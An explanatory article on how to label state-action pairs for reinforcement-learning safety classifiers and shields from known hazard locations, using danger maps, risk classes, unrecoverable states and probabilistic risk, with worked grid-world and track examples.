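# Training safety classifiers for reinforcement learning from known hazard locations

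## What is a safety classifier, and where do its labels come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. AlphaGo used it to master the board game Go, and engineers have since applied it to driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare. The program will make errors as it learns, which is a weakness wherever some errors are unacceptable.

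One remedy is a safety classifier, a learned function, separate from the program's own decision-making, that estimates whether an action is dangerous before the program carries it out. It learns from examples labeled safe or unsafe. If the designers of a training environment know where all its dangers are, they can compute these labels.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it interacts with. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, illustrate states and actions with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. A state is the situation at one moment. In this example there are only two, high battery and low battery. An action is a choice available to the agent in a given state. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one in either state, and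 when its battery is low it can also go home and recharge.

A transition is the move from one state to the next, which may be random. If a robot searches on a low battery, it keeps going with probability β, and with probability 1 − β the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, here 1 for each can and −3 for a rescue. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low".

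The agent's task is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this expected total as V(s₀) = E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. An agent following the policy from state s₀ receives a reward R(sₜ, aₜ) for each action aₜ it takes in state sₜ. V(s₀) is the sum of these rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), averaged over the possible random outcomes.

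Much of what follows concerns state-action pairs, each consisting of a situation and one action the agent could take in it. Judging such a pair makes sense only if the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, a condition Sutton and Barto call the Markov property. A car's position alone doesn't meet this condition, because whether braking now will be enough also depends on the car's speed. Often the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, and has to estimate the state from it.

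At the start the agent has no information about the transitions or the rewards, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A simple and common method is ε-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action it currently estimates to be best.

### Why a penalty comes too late

A negative reward is the natural way to discourage a dangerous action, but the agent receives it only after taking the action. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) uses five-by-five grid worlds, each with one goal cell and one lava cell. The lava is a hazard, meaning a state that the agent must never enter. The agent receives +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, and either event ends the episode. An episode also ends after fifty steps,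 with no reward.

In Q-learning, a widely used method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s, and it corrects the estimate after every step. For a move that ends the episode, the correction is Q ← Q + α(r − Q), where r is the reward received and α is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of −1. The estimate for stepping into the lava stays at 0 until the agent steps in, then falls to −0.5, and to −0.75 after it steps in again. A penalty of −1,000 would make the estimate fall further, but the agent would still have to step into the lava before the estimate changed.

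Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. A neural network may generalize from one lava cell to others, so the agent may not have to enter each one to learn to avoid it. Designers can reduce the number of accidents further by giving the agent some knowledge of danger in advance, and a safety classifier is one way to do this.

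The accidents continue even after the agent has learned about the penalty, because an ε-greedy agent still acts at random some of the time. Kenton and colleagues reduced ε to 0.05 during training. At that rate, an agent with four possible moves beside the lava will still step into it by chance about once in eighty visits. Even with exploration switched off, an agent acting on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in Communications of the ACM.

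In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) call dangers of this sort exploration risks, meaning outcomes that are both undesirable and, so far, insufficiently explored. One of their examples is an agent that falls into a hole. They note that enough experience can eliminate such risks, but the first fall could wreck a robot before it gains that experience.

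Designers can try to avoid real accidents by training the agent in a simulator, where falling into lava does no damage. Sutton and Barto observe that most current applications learn from simulated experience, but they warn that it is often difficult, and sometimes impossible, to simulate the real world faithfully enough for the learned behaviour to be safe there, especially where people are involved. Offline reinforcement learning instead learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, without exploring. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach because online exploration inherently risks violating the safety constraints. However, its data include unsafe runs as well as safe ones, so whatever system produced the data has already violated those constraints.

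### The classifier and the shield

A safety classifier is a function f that takes a state-action pair (s, a) and returns an estimate of its risk, usually a number between 0 and 1. It needs the action as well as the state because the risk depends on both. In the cell just left of the lava, for example, moving right is fatal and the other three moves are harmless. The designers choose a threshold τ, and an action counts as unsafe when f(s, a) exceeds τ.

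The number does nothing by itself. The mechanism that acts on it is the shield, which stops an unsafe action or replaces it, for instance with the agent's next-best choice. (Engineers can also connect a shield so that the agent chooses only among safe actions in the first place.)

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses "shield" in a strict sense, for a system that works from a formal model of the environment and comes with a proof that the agent will never enter a forbidden state, provided the model is correct and the shield permits only risk-free actions. If chance makes zero risk impossible, the shield computes the probability of harm and compares it with a threshold that designers can loosen or tighten. A shield that relies on a learned classifier has the same job but no such proof, because it repeats the classifier's mistakes.

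The classifier and functions close to it have several names. Kenton and colleagues use "catastrophe classifier", and Saunders and colleagues use "Blocker". The "safety critic" in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) estimates the probability of failure and deliberately errs on the high side. The "hazard critic" of Keswani and colleagues instead estimates the worst future violation of the safety constraint if the agent behaves as well as it can from then on. A value above zero means a violation is coming. *SafeLoop* (2026), a system for robots that handle objects, has a "risk predictor" whose input includes the proposed action, the current instruction, and a history of sensor readings.

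These functions do not all estimate the same thing. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and found no general definition of risk. The most important difference here is how far ahead the classifier predicts. Kenton and colleagues trained one that catches only the action just before an accident, and they say it will not help with an action that makes an accident certain many steps later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022), a state-action pair is safe only if it never leads to an unsafe state, so such an action would count as unsafe.

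### Misses and false refusals

A classifier can err by accepting an unsafe action, called a miss, or by refusing a safe one, called a false refusal. Many papers instead use "false negative" and "false positive", which can mislead because their meanings depend on whether the author counts safe or unsafe actions as the positive case.

One of the two errors is usually worse than the other. A driver waiting to turn across oncoming traffic has to judge whether each gap between cars is long enough. She loses ten seconds if she lets a long enough gap go by, but she crashes if she pulls out into one that is too short. A sensible driver therefore deliberately lets some safe gaps go.

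How many gaps the driver should let go depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an action is unsafe, M the loss from a miss and R the loss from a false refusal. The expected loss is pM for accepting the action and (1 − p)R for refusing it, so refusing is better when p is greater than R/(R + M). If a crash is ten thousand times as bad as a needless wait, the driver should refuse any gap with a crash risk above roughly one in ten thousand. The same reasoning supports setting a classifier's threshold τ far below 0.5 when a miss is much worse than a false refusal. The calculation assumes that the classifier's output is a true probability, which training alone does not ensure.

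A classifier that refuses every action has no misses, but it also prevents the agent from learning its task. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold, which causes many false refusals, and raising it until the agent can learn. Designers can also build the preference for false refusals over misses into training. The method in *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) has an adjustable misclassification cost, and raising it reduces misses but increases false refusals. Both approaches trade one kind of error for the other, and reducing both at once requires a better classifier.

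Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a safety classifier because some errors are much more serious than others. In an open five-by-five grid with lava in the centre, the goal in a corner and four possible moves, the agent can act from 23 cells, which makes 92 state-action pairs. Only four of these lead directly into the lava. A classifier that accepts every action is therefore right about 88 of the 92 pairs, or nearly 96 per cent, but misses all four unsafe ones.

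### Three sources of labels

Designers train the classifier on state-action pairs, each with a risk label. The label can be "safe" or "unsafe", one of several risk levels, or a probability. Labels can come from three sources.

One source of labels is a map of the hazards. The designers list every hazard and the rules by which actions change the state, and a program calculates where each action leads. It labels an action unsafe if the action leads into a hazard or makes one unavoidable, and safe otherwise.

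Labels can also come from accidents. As the agent acts in a simulator or in the real world, a program stores each state-action pair. The pair's label records whether an accident followed, at the next step or later in the same run.

The labels can also come from people. Someone watches the agent and steps in when it is about to do something unacceptable. Each label records whether that person blocked a given action in a given state.

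"Safe" means something different in each of the three cases. An accident is solid evidence of danger, at least for the last action before it. The absence of an accident is much weaker evidence of safety, since the agent may have been lucky or the run may have ended too soon. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* treats this as a serious obstacle because it is difficult to judge whether a pair will never lead to harm. Its method avoids "safe" labels and trains the classifier to tell pairs in runs that ended badly from pairs drawn at random from all runs. When a person lets an action pass, the label means that this person saw nothing wrong in the time available. With a map, "safe" is a conclusion about every future the rules allow, and the program can reach it for pairs that no agent has ever tried. If the designers left a hazard off the map, the label will be wrong,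 and the calculation will not reveal the error.

In practice, researchers mix these sources. The labels for *SafeLoop* come partly from rule-based detectors, which use contacts and object positions that only a simulator can supply, and partly from people who annotated video clips of real robots. In the lava grids of Kenton and colleagues, the simulator had to store the position of every lava cell, but the labels came from what happened to the agent as it moved. The stored positions could have been used to label every move in every cell before the agent took a step.

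Complete hazard knowledge, meaning a full list of the hazards in an environment together with its rules of movement, is attractive because it gives a label for every state-action pair without an accident or a human observer. But designers have such knowledge mainly for environments they built themselves, and few of those are places where an accident would matter. We therefore need to know how much of what a classifier learns from this knowledge still holds in environments where it is unavailable, and what the classifier cannot learn from it at all.

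## How does a map of hazards become a label for every action?

If the location of every hazard is known, a short program can label every action in every state before the agent takes its first step. The program counts how many steps each state is from the nearest hazard. It then finds the state each action leads to and turns that state's count into a label for the action.

### The danger map

The counts form a danger map, D, which gives the fewest steps the agent needs to reach a hazard from each state. D is 0 in a hazard, 1 where a single action leads into one, 2 where it takes two, and so on.

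Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can fill in the whole map in one pass. The search normally starts from one place and spreads outwards, reaching everything one step away before anything two steps away. Red Blob Games' *distance to any*, a tutorial for game programmers, starts it from every obstacle at once. For a danger map, the program puts all the hazards in a queue with distance 0 and works through the queue in order:

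```
for each state s:
    D[s] = infinity
for each hazard h:
    D[h] = 0
    add h to the back of the queue

while the queue is not empty:
    s = take the state at the front of the queue
    for each non-terminal state p with an action that leads to s:
        if D[p] = infinity:
            D[p] = D[s] + 1
            add p to the back of the queue
```

The search numbers each state when it first reaches it. It never has to correct a number, because it processes every state at distance 1 before any state at distance 2.

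The search runs backwards, from each state to the states that lead into it. The direction makes no difference on an open grid, where the agent can undo every move, but it matters if some moves are one-way. Suppose the agent can drop off a ledge but cannot climb back up. If there is lava at the bottom, an agent on the ledge is one step from it. If the lava is on the ledge instead, an agent at the bottom cannot reach it, but a search that ignored the direction of moves would still count the agent as one step away.

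The search also accounts for walls, because it follows only moves that the agent can make. A simpler measure is the Manhattan distance, which adds the number of rows between two cells to the number of columns. *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) uses it to measure how close a team is to failure on a grid, since it equals the number of steps when there are no barriers. But if a wall stands between a cell and the lava, the Manhattan distance may be 2 when the agent would have to take ten steps to reach the lava.

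Breadth-first search takes little computation. According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, it runs in O(n + m), so the time and memory it needs grow in proportion to the number of states n plus the number of moves m. LIRIS's *2D Distance fields and Voronoi maps* describes the alternative, comparing every cell with every hazard, as very computationally intensive. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with 100,000 hazards, that would take 100 billion comparisons, whereas breadth-first search would examine fewer than four million moves. At the speed Red Blob Games quotes, about a million cells per second, the search would take about a second.

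Robotics engineers often use the same kind of map, which they call a distance transform. Robotics 102's *Potential Field Navigation* defines it as the distance from each cell to the nearest occupied one. ROS's *Template Function beluga::nearest_obstacle_distance_map* documents one ready-made function for computing it.

The amount of computation depends on the number of states, which can be much larger than the number of cells. If the agent can face in four directions and move at ten speeds, a map with a million cells has 40 million states.

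If there are several kinds of hazard, designers can make a danger map for each kind and take the smallest number in each state. Red Blob Games recommends this for game maps because the programmer can then switch one kind of source on or off without running the search again.

### From distances to classes

The program now goes through every non-terminal state s and every action a, finds the next state s′, and gives the pair one of four classes:

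| Class | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D(s′) = 0 | The action enters a hazard |
| 1 | D(s′) = 1 | The next action could enter a hazard |
| 2 | D(s′) = 2 | The agent could enter a hazard in two more actions |
| 3 | anything else | The agent would need at least three more actions, or could never reach a hazard |

In code this takes only a few lines, because the class is the smaller of D(s′) and 3:

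```
for each non-terminal state s:
    for each action a:
        class[s, a] = min(D[next(s, a)], 3)
```

This stage requires one lookup per state-action pair. It skips terminal states, such as hazards and the goal, because the agent takes no action there.

### A worked example

Suppose a grid has five rows and five columns, both numbered from 0. There is lava at (0,2), (1,2), (3,2) and (4,2), where the first number is the row. The agent starts at (2,0) on the left edge and must reach the goal at (2,4) on the right edge. The only gap in the lava is at (2,2), so every route to the goal passes through that cell. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into the outer wall.

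Breadth-first search gives this danger map:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 (start) | 2 | 1 (gap) | 2 | ∞ (goal) |
| Row 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The episode ends at the goal, so the agent can never reach the lava from there and D is infinite. If the agent could keep walking, D would be 3. Moves into the goal are class 3 in either case.

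Without the four lava cells and the goal, the grid has 20 states with four actions each, which makes 80 state-action pairs to label. Cell (1,1) has lava on its right, so moving right is class 0. Moving up leads to (0,1), which also has lava beside it, so it is class 1. Moving left or down leads to a cell two steps from the lava, so both are class 2. From the start cell, moving up, down or right is class 2, and moving left into the wall is class 3 because the agent stays in a cell three steps from the lava.

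Across the grid, 10 pairs are class 0, 26 are class 1, 37 are class 2 and 7 are class 3. The agent's shortest route takes four steps along row 2, with classes 2, 1, 2 and 3 in order.

### Which classes should the shield refuse?

Designers must still choose a cutoff between the four classes to separate safe actions from unsafe ones. They may be inclined to set it well above class 0 as a precaution. The table compares the three possible cutoffs on this grid.

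| Classes refused | Pairs refused, of 80 | Safe pairs refused, of 70 | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Reach the goal in four steps |
| 0 and 1 | 36 | 26 (37%) | Move about on the left side only |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 73 | 63 (90%) | Stay at the start |

Refusing class 0 alone is enough to keep the agent out of the lava, since an agent cannot enter a hazard without taking a class 0 action. The other 70 pairs are all safe, because from every cell without lava the agent has at least one move that avoids the lava, and this remains true however long it goes on moving. (In other environments, an agent may reach an unrecoverable state, from which it can no longer avoid the hazard, and then some actions of higher classes are unsafe too.)

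A second advantage of the shield that refuses only class 0 is that it would never block an agent that is already safe, because an agent that stays out of the lava by itself never takes a class 0 action. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call a shield with this property maximally permissive.

If the shield also blocks class 1 actions, it blocks the move from (2,1) into the gap, because the gap has lava above and below it. The agent can then visit only six cells, the five in the left column and (2,1). It can no longer reach the goal, and it is no safer than before, since blocking class 0 actions already prevented every accident.

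If the shield also refuses class 2, the agent's only permitted action at the start is to push against the wall. In 13 of the 20 labelled states, the shield would refuse all four actions. The agent in this example never reaches those states, but one that started elsewhere might, and the shield would then need another rule. The shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) permits the least risky actions when none passes the test.

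Whether the agent can still do its task depends on the width of the passage, not on the percentages in the table. Of the 26 safe actions that a shield refusing classes 0 and 1 would block, only the move from (2,1) into the gap cuts the agent off from the goal. Under this rule, the agent needs a gap at least three cells wide, so that it can walk down the middle with a free cell on each side. If the shield also refuses class 2, the gap must be at least five cells wide. A designer who tests these rules only in an open field might therefore not notice that they stop the agent at narrow doors.

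Training the classifier better would not solve this problem. If the designers mark classes 0 and 1 as unsafe, a classifier that learns these labels perfectly will refuse all 26 safe actions. It would still get a perfect test score if the designers computed the test labels the same way.

The well-known island navigation task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) treats only class 0 as unsafe. An agent has to reach a goal without touching the surrounding water. It receives its Manhattan distance to the nearest water, and the safety constraint requires only that this distance stay above zero, so the agent may walk along the shore without limit. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses the same environment and notes that moving away from the goal there coincides with reaching the water. Moving toward the goal on the island therefore also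 helps the agent avoid the water, whereas in the grid with the gap the agent has to pass between two lava cells to make progress.

### When the finer classes help

D measures how close the agent is to a hazard. Being close is dangerous only if the agent might not turn away, and in the grid above, a shield that refuses class 0 actions ensures that it does. The finer classes are useful where nothing guarantees this, or where the response to a high-risk label is milder than refusal.

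The assurance does not hold if the agent does not always move where it intends to. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses grids in which each move has some chance of going in a random unintended direction. Suppose this chance is 10 per cent in the grid with the gap, so that each of the three unintended directions has a probability of 1/30. When an agent in the gap tries to move right, it has a 2/30 chance, or about 7 per cent, of ending up in the lava above or below. Entering the gap is still a class 1 action, even though it now exposes the agent to this risk.

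Even here, distance is only a rough guide to risk. The cell (0,1), like the gap, has D = 1, but it has lava on only one side. An agent that steps left from (0,1) slips into the lava with probability 1/30, half the risk it faces when leaving the gap, yet moves into either cell have the same class.

Designers who know the probabilities can calculate the risk directly. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of a state-action pair as the probability that the agent will eventually reach an unsafe state if it takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible:

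risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and p(s′) is the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from s′. The sum is over all possible next states. Their software calculates the risk of every state-action pair once, before training, and the shield blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold.

The experiment used a grid where slippery tiles near lava moved the agent north or south with probability 0.1. It tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and averaged the results over five runs. Both shields kept the agent at a minimum distance from the lava that depended on the threshold, and the agent had few accidents. Without a shield, the agent learned the task reasonably well but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Keeping a distance was therefore the right policy on slippery ground, and the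 designers did not have to guess the distance because it followed from the probabilities.

The right policy can also depend on how long the agent is exposed to the risk. In the grid with the gap and a 10 per cent chance of slipping, an agent that heads for the goal has about an 8 per cent risk of falling into the lava. If it instead waits at the start, pushing against the wall and returning whenever it slips, its risk is about 1 per cent over fifty steps. But if it waited forever, it would eventually fall in. Waiting is therefore safer than crossing in a short episode but not in a very long one. A rule that refuses all actions below a certain class cannot account for the length of the episode.

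When chance plays a part, designers who accept some risk must choose between a guarantee of safety and the agent's freedom, whereas on the grid without slipping, the shield that refuses only class 0 provides both. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot both keep the total probability of harm within a limit and leave alone every agent that already respects the limit. Suppose that a coin toss puts the agent in one of two rooms, each with a harmless exit and a fatal one, and that the designers accept a 50 per cent risk overall. An agent that takes the fatal exit in only one of the rooms respects the limit, so a shield that leaves such agents alone must permit that exit. Because this applies to either room, the shield must permit both fatal exits, and an agent that always picks the fatal exit will then certainly come to harm.

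The finer classes can also give a warning. *REACT* (2025), a collision-avoidance system for self-driving cars, combines the risks from surrounding traffic into one number and compares it with two thresholds to set the current risk level. In *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, coming too close to a failure state makes a manager program choose again which team member should act. A false alarm does much less harm in such systems than in a shield, because the car or the team can continue towards its goal.

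The agent itself can also benefit from knowing the distance, if its learning algorithm uses it. The two algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested on the island ignored the distance and stepped into the water more than 100 times before solving the task. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) added the distance to the agent's input. Each episode used one of four versions of the island, picked at random, with different starts, goals and water cells. Without the distance, the agent avoided the water so strongly that it moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. With the distance, it learned to expect low rewards one step from the water and high rewards three steps from it, explored more of the island, and learned the best route.

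This is nearly the opposite of what happens when a shield refuses classes 0 to 2 in the grid with the gap. There, the distance keeps the agent at the start, whereas on the island it helped the agent to leave. The difference is that Mani and colleagues' agent could weigh the distance against the reward and still walk along the shore where the route required it. It had no protection from accidents while it was learning, however, so the distance does not replace the shield. (In most environments nobody can supply the true distance, and the method they go on to propose estimates it from the agent's own experience.)

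Finally, designers can use the classes to mark areas where an agent should not explore at random. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (2024) does this on a ten-by-ten grid with a moving obstacle. It marks the states from which random or poorly chosen actions could lead to a collision within two steps, and trains a classifier to recognise them from the distance to the obstacle and the directions the agent and the obstacle are moving in. The classifier labelled 92 per cent of the states correctly. These labels suit an agent that is about to act at random, but they would be too strict for a shield that checks each action and can block the last one before a collision.

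The directions in that classifier's input matter because distance alone is a poor measure of danger when objects are moving. A robot moving slowly past a wall may be in less danger than one farther away that is driving straight at it. *DUGM-R* (2026), a navigation system for mobile robots, uses a network to score the risk of a collision within a fixed number of steps if the robot continues with its normal policy. The score depends on the robot's direction and speed as well as the obstacles around it, although it is not a calibrated probability. At high speed, judging danger by distance alone can be fatal. A car going too fast to stop may still be several steps from the wall, so the procedure puts all its actions in class 3, even though none of them can prevent the crash.

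## When is harm already unavoidable before a hazard is reached?

A danger map does not show when a car is going too fast to stop. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h, one metre from the curb. Even braking hard, at 8 m/s², it needs about 31 metres to stop. The same car at the same speed is safe a kilometre from the curb, because the driver has many ways to avoid a collision.

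A car one metre from the curb is in an unrecoverable state if it has not yet reached a hazard but every sequence of actions leads to one. A character in the video game CoinRun can be in a similar position after it jumps, if it will land on a hazard several steps later. The driver made the fatal mistake earlier, and a program has to find the unrecoverable states before it can label that mistake correctly.

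### Finding the unrecoverable states

The program builds a set U, starting with the hazards. It then adds every state whose actions all lead into U. Each addition may make further states qualify, so the program repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. Apart from the hazards, U then contains exactly the unrecoverable states. In any state outside U where the agent must act, at least one action keeps it out of U, so it can stay out for as long as it keeps acting.

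An action is unsafe if it leads into U, and safe otherwise.

The program doesn't have to recheck every state in every round. It can count how many ways out each state still has:

```
for each non-terminal state s:
    ways_out[s] = number of actions in s
for each hazard h:
    add h to U and to the back of the queue

while the queue is not empty:
    u = take the state at the front of the queue
    for each non-terminal state s and action a with next(s, a) = u:
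        ways_out[s] = ways_out[s] - 1
        if ways_out[s] = 0:
            add s to U and to the back of the queue
```

This procedure is nearly the same as the one for the danger map, which numbers a state as soon as one of its actions leads to a numbered state. Here, the program adds a state only when all of that state's actions lead to states already added. It handles each state-action pair at most once, so it is about as fast as breadth-first search.

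In the five-by-five grid with a gap in the lava, the procedure adds no states to the set of hazards, because the agent has a safe move in every cell. It does add states once the agent has momentum.

### Stopping before the end of a track

Suppose an agent drives along a track with positions 0 to 9, and everything from position 10 onwards is a hazard. Its speed can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each action changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1 within those limits, and the agent then moves forward by its new speed. A state is a position and a speed, so (4,2) means position 4 at speed 2. There are 40 states outside the hazard.

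An agent that brakes as hard as it can from speed 3 moves two cells, then one, then stops, so it needs three free cells ahead of it. The table gives the same calculation for each speed.

| Speed | Cells covered while braking | Last position from which the agent can stop | Unrecoverable positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7, 8 and 9 |

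The four unrecoverable states are (9,2), (7,3), (8,3) and (9,3). The first round of the repetition adds (9,2), (8,3) and (9,3), because every action in these states takes the agent to position 10 or beyond. The second round adds (7,3), because braking there leads to (9,2) and the other two actions lead straight into the hazard.

Suppose the agent accelerates in (4,2). Its speed rises to 3 and it moves to (7,3), where it is three cells from the hazard but can no longer stop in time. An agent standing still at (9,0) is only one cell from the hazard but is safe, because it can stay where it is. The danger map gives both states a value of 1, because a single action from either could lead into the hazard.

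Unrecoverable states affect the choice of cutoff. The 36 recoverable states have 108 state-action pairs, of which 18 are unsafe. Seven of these enter the hazard immediately, and the other 11 lead to an unrecoverable state. A shield that refuses only class 0 actions, which was the best rule on the grid, would therefore miss those 11. For example, an agent could accelerate from (0,0) through (1,1) and (3,2) to (6,3), then keep its speed and reach (9,3). The shield would not refuse any action until (9,3), where a crash would already be certain.

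Refusing class 1 as well would catch all 18 unsafe pairs, but it would also refuse 15 of the 90 safe ones. Worse, the agent could still reach (6,3), where all three of its actions are class 1. Braking there is safe and the other two actions are fatal, but a shield based only on the classes cannot distinguish braking from the other two.

At higher speeds the error affects even class 3, as it did for the car driving too fast toward a wall. If the top speed were 10, an agent at that speed would need 45 free cells to brake. A hazard starting 45 cells ahead would leave only 44, so the agent could not avoid it despite still being five steps away.

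A shield that uses the unrecoverable set avoids these errors. It lets the agent accelerate freely from (0,0) to (6,3), then allows only braking for three moves, until the agent stops at (9,0).

### Safe sets in control theory

Control engineers worked on this problem before it became important in reinforcement learning. They call the method of tracing states backwards from a hazard "backward reachability". *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the methods and defines a safe set as a hazard-free set of states that some policy can keep the system inside forever. The largest such set, called the maximal safe set or viability kernel, consists of every state outside U.

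Finding a safe set is usually easy. A robot that never moves will not bump into anything in a still room, but Hsu and colleagues note that it may not satisfy customers. They also describe self-driving prototypes that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Finding a safe set large enough for the agent to do its job is harder, and the largest one leaves it the most freedom. A shield based on this maximal safe set also needs no information about the agent's task, since the set depends only on the hazards and the rules of movement. Designers can therefore use the same labels when they change the reward.

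Engineers often calculate a number for each state instead of a yes or no. Let g(s) be a margin that is negative in a hazard and zero or more elsewhere, such as the distance to the nearest hazard. The safety value V satisfies

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(next(s, a)) }

V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will have from state s onward if it acts as well as possible. If V(s) is negative, the agent cannot avoid the hazard. On the track, the margin can be defined as 9 minus the position. V is then 4 at (4,2), 0 at (9,0) and −1 at (7,3), so it separates the two states that the danger map treats alike. Designers who want several risk classes on a track like this could base them on V, which takes speed into account.

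The idea of replacing a yes-or-no outcome with a number comes from Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Isaacs showed that one can determine whether a pursuer catches an evader by letting the pursuer minimise the closest distance between them while the evader maximises it. The pursuer wins if that distance falls below the capture radius.

*The Safety Filter* also reports that the computation needed to find V on a grid of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the method to about six continuous variables. Six variables with 100 values each make a trillion states. A simplified model can sometimes avoid this limit. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), the safety analysis treated a four-rotor drone as a single moving point, and the drone learned to fly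 by trial and error without crashing.

Another way around the limit is to learn V from experience. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) did this in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. They could not just apply the equation for V repeatedly, because that can leave errors uncorrected. Suppose a learner on the track starts with an estimate of −1 for every recoverable state. The best next state then also appears to be worth −1, so each update gives −1 again, and the estimates stay wrong even though the learner can stop.

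Fisac and colleagues solved this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), maxₐ V(next(s, a)) }

The first term pulls each estimate towards the agent's current margin, so errors shrink with every update. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that one can read γ as the probability that the episode continues, and that the solution approaches the original V as γ approaches 1.

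Lowering γ gives the present margin more weight, which can make the learner mistake an unrecoverable state for a safe one. On the track, (7,3) has a margin of 2. If V in the hazard at position 10 is −1, the discounted equation gives (7,3) a value of about −0.61 when γ is 0.9, which is correctly negative. When γ is 0.7, the value is +0.11, which wrongly labels the state safe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) makes a related criticism, that some discounted formulations gain stability by changing what the original value meant. Designers with a complete map of a small environment avoid this problem by using the counting procedure above, which needs no discount.

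### When an action can have several outcomes

On the track, each action has only one possible result. If chance plays a part, the designers can treat it as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this version of the procedure. At each step, the program adds every state in which every action could lead into the set. The procedure still runs in time proportional to the size of the model.

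The article tests this approach on a delivery drone that has to avoid buildings and a second drone. The shield was designed for the case where the second drone tries to cause a collision. Over five training runs, the shielded agent had no collisions and learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

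Assuming the worst can also make a task impossible. Suppose the agent in the five-by-five grid moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Every move from the gap at (2,2) might then end in the lava, so this shield would never let the agent cross.

The alternative is to use Pranger and Könighofer's risk(s, a), which averages p, the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a hazard, over the states an action might lead to. The program then has to find p itself. It is 1 in a hazard and 0 in a safe terminal state such as the goal. In every other state, it is the risk of the best action available:

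p(s) = minₐ risk(s, a) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

If every action has only one possible result, p is always 0 or 1, and the states with p = 1 are the hazards and the unrecoverable states.

To solve these equations, the program sets p to 1 in the hazards and 0 everywhere else, then updates every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. The equations can have more than one solution, and starting from 0 outside the hazards leads to the smallest, which is the correct one. In the grid, for example, p = 0.2 in every cell left of the gap would also satisfy the equations, but it is too high because an agent there can push against the left wall forever without any danger.

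In the grid, only the gap itself has a p above 0, apart from the lava. From every other cell the agent can move away from the lava, and slipping sideways does it no harm. In the gap, the best it can do is move left or right, with a 0.1 chance of slipping into the lava above and the same chance of slipping into the lava below, so p is 0.2. This gives the following risks:

| Cell | Action | Calculation | Risk | Class in the danger map |
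|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | UP or DOWN | 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| (1,1) | UP | 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| (2,1) | RIGHT | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 | 1 |
| (2,2) | LEFT or RIGHT | 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.2 | 2 |

Here the distance classes rank the actions' risk in the wrong order. Moving out of the gap is the riskiest action in the table, but it is class 2 because it leads to a cell two steps from the lava.

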